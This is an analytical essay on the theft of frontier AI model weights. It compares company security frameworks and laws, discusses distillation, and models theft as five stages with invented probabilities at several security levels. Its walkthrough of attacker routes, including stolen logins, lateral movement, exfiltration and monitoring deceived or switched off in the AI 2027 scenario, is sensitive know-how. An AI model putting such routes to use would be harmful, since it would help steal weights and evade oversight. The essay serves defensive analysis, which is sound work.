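The main AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling dangerous models. Most include something about protecting weights, and Anthropic's is the most specific about which attackers the company aims to keep out.

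In February 2026 Anthropic stated that its protections, called ASL-3, covered cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not three other kinds of thief. The first was any state-sponsored programme that specifically targeted the company, "e.g., through novel attack chains or insider compromise". The second was about ten non-state actors with "state-level resourcing or backing" that could build new attacks from zero-days. The third was sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined broadly enough to include anyone who could request temporary access to the systems that process the weights.

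Anthropic's promise covers some state-backed criminals but not others. A gang that steals a model in the hope of selling it to a government is an ordinary criminal group, so it is covered. If a state handler picks Anthropic as the target, the gang becomes part of a state programme aimed at the company, and Anthropic does not promise to stop it, even though the hackers, their tools and the stolen login may be the same. The examples in the exclusion suggest that Anthropic meant to exclude attackers who use sophisticated methods, whoever their customer is, but the wording does not make this clear.

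The controls work the same way regardless of who pays the intruder. Only devices that Anthropic has approved can log in to systems that hold weights, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, which Anthropic says is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own computers. These measures all apply directly to an intermediary with a stolen login. The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim the controls will hold if a state also supplies zero-days or recruits an employee.

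It may also become harder to tell the groups apart. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI had largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that state-sponsored operations used to have over individuals. If so, more than ten non-state groups may soon have the abilities that Anthropic attributes only to exceptional ones.

Anthropic used to have a more ambitious aim. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes an early version of its policy, which said non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights and even states should be unable to do so without significant expense. The current policy, from 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do, and lists RAND's SL4 under the latter. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company ought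 to be trying hard to meet the standard it recommends to everyone else. Anthropic could answer that expensive security helps less if a thief can steal a similar model from a competitor, but that argument is weaker if the competitors' models are less similar.

Other companies have made vaguer commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of security controls without promising to stop a particular grade of attacker. It does say that a model used only inside the company may need more protection than a public one. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as an exception among such policies and calls for a minimum standard that would defeat OC4 attackers. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could help substantially with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for those that could automate AI research.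 In 2025, xAI aimed to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor".

| Document | Thieves it names | Criminals working for a state |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2026 | Most non-state attackers and less sophisticated insiders | Covered if they act alone, probably not if a state directs them at the company |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | No fixed grade | Unstated |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | RAND levels that rise with the model's abilities | Covered in part at SL3, more fully at SL4 |
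| xAI's framework, 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Left to the company |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Required only if the company expects them |

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models, with heavier duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that published a modest plan and followed it would comply. Breaking a published commitment could bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

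The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore not have to report that an intelligence service had copied its model and used it quietly for spying. Any reports that developers do file are confidential.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each must set a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for states, and any others it expects. The Code does not mention state-backed criminals, but after the Yahoo indictment a company could hardly claim not to expect them. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office within days about a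 serious breach in which someone takes weights, even if nobody is hurt. This duty is much wider than California's, but it doesn't make the theft public either.

The Code exempts companies from protecting a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for a model considered on its own, since a thief gains little by stealing it. But the duty to protect an ageing model can then end as soon as a better one is available to download, even if the ageing model shares a network with the company's next model.

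American securities law may do more to reveal a theft than either. Since 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a frontier model would surely matter to investors, but the attorney general might seek to delay its disclosure. The rule already applies to Microsoft and Google's parent company, and will apply to Anthropic once its shares are listed.

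### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The newspaper relied on two anonymous people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

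Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, similarly told the newspaper on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She thought that the measures needed for a higher level, such as isolated networks, could slow the companies' work, and that the companies would need classified intelligence and specialist help from the government. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

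The published accounts do not identify the assessors, date the assessments or list the requirements that the companies failed. A single level also does not show which of a company's protections are strong and which are weak. A company might have excellent login security and weak checks on suppliers, or the reverse, and only strong login security would do much to stop an intermediary with a stolen password.

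Part of the report does not depend on an anonymous source, because Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. The new claim is that the companies may fall short of SL3 itself. If so, even a gang without a state's help might get further than Anthropic's stated aims imply. But "slightly below" could equally mean that the companies lack one measure that has little to do with logins.

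The Greek news site Protothema reported both companies' replies. Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security, that companies and governments had to work together on it, and that it needed to invest more. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and mentioned several layers of protection, including AI tools. As reported, neither reply disputed the rating. This is only weak evidence that the rating is accurate, because companies often avoid discussing their weaknesses in detail.

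An Anthropic spokesperson also told the newspaper that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, Ynet reported. Chief executive Dario Amodei had announced the delay on 30 November, before the article appeared. He said it was for alignment as well as security, and that no incident had prompted it. Six weeks is long enough to remove old accounts, narrow permissions or find forgotten copies of weights, but Bengio and colleagues expect secure buildings and supply chains to take years.

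OpenAI tightened its security in 2025 by keeping internal systems offline unless staff had approval to connect them, introducing biometric entry checks and letting employees see only the projects they were cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI said these steps were not a response to any particular incident.

The companies' security has probably improved. In 2024, insiders at leading laboratories described their security to Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, and The Washington Times (2024) called some of it "pitiful". Security near SL3 would be a real improvement. But the models have since become more valuable, and the companies now keep them in more places.

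### Distillation, the cheaper route

A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips for the extra training and some way of buying the answers. The resulting model imitates the strong one better on the kinds of task covered by the questions than on others.

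Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the technique is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competitors. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distilling Claude through more than 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI through more than 3.4 million and MiniMax through over 13 million, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities*. Moonshot's alleged exchanges focused on programming, computer vision and long tasks that use tools.

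On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters later reported that, in talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American companies and agencies have an interest in the official's explanation, since it credits Chinese progress to copying.

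The roughly 16 million answers would have cost the companies about $480,000, assuming 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens. Even ten times as much would be trivial beside the billions that a frontier developer spends on research.

Anthropic now tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases some of the text Claude writes between steps of a long task. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the protected transcripts improved clearly less at programming and hacking than models trained on unprotected ones, but the results in biology were mixed. As of August 2026, the full set of defences applied to only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone determined to get around them.

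### Does distillation make theft less attractive?

Distillation probably reduces a commercial developer's need to steal weights. It costs little, requires no break-in, carries hardly any risk of prison and produces models good enough to sell. Transformer reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. Such models are also useful to spies. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* argues that freely available models are now extremely useful for several kinds of hacking. A government that can download one of these has less reason to risk a confrontation by stealing a slightly better model.

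An intelligence service may care more about what distillation misses. A distiller learns only from the model's answers, and companies block many requests about hacking and weapons, the subjects that might interest a service most. A company can also keep its best model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Someone who stole the weights would have the full model, including any abilities nobody had thought to ask about, and could distil from it in private indefinitely.

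Gekker and colleagues warn that a rival state could steal weights and erase what may be years of technological advantage. Years seems too high for a single model when the gap is months. The estimate would be more plausible if the leading companies pulled ahead again or kept a much stronger model for their own research.

Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it makes other ways of copying its models harder. Stricter checks on customers, longer storage of their requests and defences against distillation all make it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers, but they don't make the weights harder to steal. Distillers who lose their accounts may settle for a weaker model or look for better-hidden accounts instead of stealing the weights, but companies would be unwise to count on that while their security stays near SL3.

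Thieves can also use stolen logins to collect answers for distillation, a method that falls between buying answers and taking weights. Anthropic counts about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they improve the copy. Someone with the contractors' two weeks of access to Mythos Preview could have collected that many by asking one question every two minutes. At 30 kilobytes each, the answers would total 300 megabytes, which a limit designed to stop a terabyte might easily let through. Nothing suggests that the contractors tried this. An intermediary who failed to reach the weights but found an account with access to an unreleased model would still have something to offer his handler.

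## A worked example with an AI company as the target

People preparing for a theft of frontier weights have no confirmed case to study, so some of them write scenarios, which are detailed, invented sequences of events. They have to decide who gets in, by what route, and what the company notices, so readers can dispute particular steps. A scenario is not evidence that its events are likely, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely because one more thing has to happen as described.

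### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario that includes a theft of weights, describes an AI race between the United States and China. During 2026, China's leaders consider when to steal from OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American AI developer. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers use an insider's access to take a model called Agent-2 in under two hours. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails because it started too late.

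No criminals take part in the story, but any AI company can examine its assumptions. One assumption is that a state gets only one chance to steal the weights. Yahoo's security staff saw the same intruders return to the user database for more than a year, which suggests that a victim may notice a theft and still fail to prevent the next one. Another is that monitoring raises an alarm but doesn't stop the transfer. A company can test whether its own monitoring would stop a transfer or only raise an alarm.

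The scenario is inconsistent about that alarm. In the main story, a monitoring program detects the unusual transfer, but a longer explanation of the theft assumes that the thieves have deceived the monitoring or switched it off. The difference matters to a defender, who could improve a working alarm until it stops the transfer.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They wrote roughly what they thought most likely on broad matters, such as the timing and the government's involvement, but knew that many of the specific details were improbable. Always choosing the most likely event would not have worked, because a story written that way would never include something extraordinary that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, even though the chance of at least one such event in two years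 is about 52 per cent.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction that persuades through its vividness. He compared it to an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in which many people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly find a theft by Chinese spies with an insider's login more believable than a theft by anyone. Marcus's doubts about how soon AI will become superhuman matter less here, because a state may want the models that exist now.

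AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measured progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track. It did not grade the predictions about security.

### The security forecast behind the story

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to those predictions, Dean (2025) adapted RAND's security levels by asking whether a company could, 95 per cent of the time, stop a given grade of attacker from taking the weights within two months. Dean expected the leading American company to be slightly above level 3 in December 2026 and to reach level 5 a year later, with a great deal of government help.

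Dean also assumed that by the end of 2026 about 20 of the company's 2,000 employees with privileged access would be leaking secrets to China. That is 1 per cent, twice the rate Dean took from the history of spies in the Manhattan Project. On this assumption, an intelligence service might not need criminals to get a login.

The forecast used two small polls of people at AI security workshops. In the November 2024 poll, 21 of 27 respondents (78 per cent) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. That percentage is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of a theft, because someone who put the chance at 55 per cent and someone who put it at 95 per cent could both have agreed. People who attend such workshops also probably worry about theft more than most people do.

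In the other poll, ten people gave an average chance of 47 per cent that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. Dean adjusted this upwards because the scenario has the government closely involved. The forecast therefore depends partly on the scenario it is supposed to explain.

Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Dean lists a 4-terabyte model for the end of 2025 and says that stealing it requires a rate of 1 terabyte a month, but at that rate the theft would take four months instead of two. The forecast puts frontier models at 8 to 10 terabytes around the time of the theft, but the scenario's file is only about 3 terabytes. A file of the forecast size would take about three times as long to copy at the same speed.

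### Five stages, seen by the defender

*AI 2027* leaves out criminals, but a simpler example can include them. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, a 1-terabyte model and security at about SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic professionals. An intermediary tries to steal the weights using an employee's login. An attempt here means a whole campaign against the company, which might last months.

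The intermediary begins by getting a working login. Criminals did this to Snowflake's customers, and prosecutors say Belan did it at Yahoo. RAND also cites the breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager. That breach started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Physical security keys, and a rule against using work accounts on personal machines, prevent much of this. The company may see no sign of the theft, because it can happen entirely on an employee's home computer. But the company might find its employees' details in data that criminals are selling, or hear from someone who typed a password into a suspicious page.

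Next, the thief has to use the login to get into the company's systems. A reused password worked at Dropbox, and a guessed one worked at Microsoft. If the company lets only approved devices connect, the thief needs the employee's laptop as well as the password. The usual sign of a stolen login is its use from an unfamiliar device or network, but this sign is weak because employees also trigger it when they travel or replace their phones. A security team that sees hundreds of these alerts a week may stop reading them closely.

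The intruder then has to get from that first account to a system that can read the weights. No public case shows an outsider doing this at a frontier AI company, and the hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. The closest precedents are Belan's route to Yahoo's user database and the SVR's route from a Microsoft test account to some of the company's source code. A company can block this step by letting very few accounts read the weights, granting access only for short periods and requiring a second person to approve each request.

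This third stage also leaves some of the clearest signs. An account may ask for permissions that its owner's job does not require, an approval may appear that the approver does not remember giving, or someone may open a decoy file. These events seldom have an innocent cause, so the security team has time to investigate every one.

An intruder who reaches the right system still needs to copy the whole weights file in readable form. Belan allegedly copied at least part of Yahoo's backup, and the Snowflake thieves copied AT&T's call records. An interface that returns only the model's answers would prevent the copying, and encryption would make a copied file useless to someone without the key. If the company logs every use of the weights, it may notice an account reading the entire file when no update is due, or requesting a key that account has never used.

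Finally, the intruders have to get the copy out before anyone stops them. Those who read the State Department's email had about a month before the department noticed. Copying 1 terabyte takes about nine days at 10 Mbit/s, and a strict egress limit can stretch that to years. The signs of a theft in progress are an unusual amount of outgoing data or a connection to a new destination. At SL4, RAND expects the security team to try to steal the company's own weights, both by hand and with automated tests, which is probably the best way to learn whether anyone would notice a real theft.

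### Three versions of the attack

In one version the criminals work alone and hope to find a buyer. In another, a state protects them from arrest and tells them whom to target, but does not lend them a zero-day. In the last, they break in and sell the entry to an intelligence service, whose officers do the rest. The percentages below are invented to show how the calculation works. Each is the chance that a stage succeeds if all the earlier ones have:

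| Stage | Criminals alone | Criminals with state help | Criminals sell the entry to a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a staff login | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Open company systems with it | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Access still works at the handover | Not needed | Not needed | 80% |
| Reach a system that can read the weights | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Copy the file in readable form | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the copy out unnoticed | 50% | 50% | 70% |
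| Whole theft | 2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The last row is the product of the others. For criminals alone, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

In this example, state help roughly doubles the criminals' chance of success through small gains at three stages. A zero-day could do more, though an intelligence service has good reasons not to lend one. If a zero-day raised the chance of reaching the weights from 30 to 50 per cent, the overall chance of success would rise from 4.3 to 7.2 per cent.

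The sale to a service has the highest total, even though it adds a step that can fail, because more skilled people carry out the difficult stages. If the company investigated compromised accounts so quickly that access survived the handover only 20 per cent of the time, the total would fall from 6.3 to 1.6 per cent. Faster investigation would also help against criminals who did not sell the access, though the table has no separate row for it.

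Halving the chance of success at any one stage halves the overall chance of theft, so comparing proportional cuts does not show which stage matters most. A cut of ten percentage points, however, has a larger effect at a stage where the chance is lower. For criminals working alone, cutting the chance of reaching the weights from 20 to 10 per cent halves the overall chance, while cutting the chance of copying the file from 80 to 70 per cent reduces it by an eighth.

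Most of the difference between the criminals and the service also comes from the stage of reaching the weights. If the criminals were as good at this stage as the service, their total would rise from 2 to 5 per cent with nothing else changed. On these figures, the company gains most by separating ordinary accounts from the weights. This result depends on the guess of 20 per cent for this stage, and the figure would be much higher at a company where dozens of forgotten accounts can read the weights.

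### Moving from SL2 to SL3 or SL4

The next table applies the same method to the most dangerous version, in which criminals sell the entry to a service. The SL2 column repeats the figures above, and the others are equally invented:

| Stage | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get a staff login | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| They open company systems with it | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Access still works at the handover | 80% | 60% | 50% |
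| Officers reach a system that can read the weights | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| They copy the file in readable form | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| The copy leaves unnoticed | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Whole theft | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

The first row barely changes, because logins are often stolen on machines the company does not control. The other rows reflect measures in RAND's levels. At SL3 the company enforces its security rules on every device that joins the network, checks frequently for signs of compromise and lets staff use the weights only through restricted software. At SL4 it isolates the storage, requires secure hardware for access and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave.

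SL3 would hamper criminals more than intelligence officers, because RAND designed it to stop criminals. If criminals working alone had chances of 40, 25, 10, 25 and 40 per cent at the five stages, their overall chance of success would fall from 2 to 0.1 per cent. With state help, if the chances were 50, 40, 15, 25 and 40 per cent, the overall chance would be 0.3 per cent.

A company can benefit from part of SL4 before meeting all of it. If it met SL3 and added only the hardware limit on outgoing data, the figure for the last stage in the table would fall from 50 to 10 per cent and the total from 0.6 to 0.12 per cent. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, but says a company in a hurry may have to start early on the measures that take longest.

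The table also shows how much an insider would help. If an employee with access to company systems worked for the service, as in *AI 2027*, the first three rows would no longer apply. The remaining rows give a 32 per cent chance of theft at SL2, 10 per cent at SL3 and 0.5 per cent at SL4, and better login security would not change these figures.

### Stages that succeed or fail together

A result as low as 0.01 per cent should arouse suspicion. Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if each one accounts for what success at the earlier steps reveals about the company and the thief, which people find hard to estimate.

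In arguing against *AI 2027*, Marcus supposed that its ending required eight separate developments, gave each a 5 per cent chance and treated them as independent for simplicity. Multiplying those chances gives about 4 in 100 billion. But if the first few developments had happened, the world would already look much more like the scenario, and 5 per cent would be too low for each of the rest.

*Multiple stage fallacy* describes the same mistake in forecasts of Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination. The statistician Nate Silver apparently judged Trump's chances in the later contests by how they looked at the start. He should have judged them on the assumption that Trump had already won the early ones.

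Assuming that the stages of a theft are independent can make it look much less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose a theft has five stages and each succeeds half the time on average. If the stages are independent, the whole theft succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time (0.5^5). Now suppose that each stage succeeds 80 per cent of the time at the half of companies that are careless, and 20 per cent of the time at the half that are careful. Each stage still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole theft now succeeds about 16 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8^5 + 0.5 × 0.2^5). A thief who has got through four stages is almost certainly inside a careless company, and so has about an 80 per cent chance of getting through the fifth.

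The SL4 figure has a similar problem, because it assumes that the protections cover every copy of the weights. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a forgotten copy exists with only SL2 protection, and that the thieves would target it instead. The total would then be about 0.3 per cent, more than 30 times the figure in the table. In that case, searching for forgotten copies would reduce the risk more than strengthening the protection of the known ones.

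### Attempts that repeat

The tables also cover only one attempt. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98^20). In the version where criminals sell the entry, 20 attempts would raise the chance from 6.3 to 73 per cent at SL2, and from 0.6 to 11 per cent at SL3. Even Dean's standard for a robust defence, which stops 95 per cent of attempts, would leave a 64 per cent chance of at least one theft in 20 attempts.

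These totals are sensitive to small errors in the starting figure. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that someone who adds up many slightly exaggerated chances will make almost anything look likely. Adding 2 per cent 20 times gives 40 per cent, but the correct total is 33 per cent. If the true chance per attempt is 1 per cent, the total for 20 attempts falls to 18 per cent.

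Attempts on the same company are not independent either. A control that stops the first gang will probably stop the next one if it tries the same thing. Suppose one company in ten is weak enough for each attempt to have a 20 per cent chance, and the others cannot be robbed this way. The average chance per attempt is still 2 per cent, but 20 attempts on a company chosen at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The company may also close the gap after noticing an attempt, or the intruders may learn how its network is arranged from an attempt it misses.

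Repeated attempts widen the gap between criminals with and without a state's protection. If the police usually caught an unprotected gang after five attempts, its 2 per cent chance per attempt would give it about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A protected gang that could make 20 attempts at 4.3 per cent each would have a 59 per cent chance. Most of that increase comes from the extra attempts, so protection from arrest may be worth more to the gang than any help with a single break-in.

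AI could also increase the number of attempts. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concludes that AI agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks by themselves, including finding new flaws. If agents let criminals make 200 independent attempts on a company at SL3, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent. At SL2, with a 2 per cent chance per attempt, the chance would be about the same after only ten attempts.
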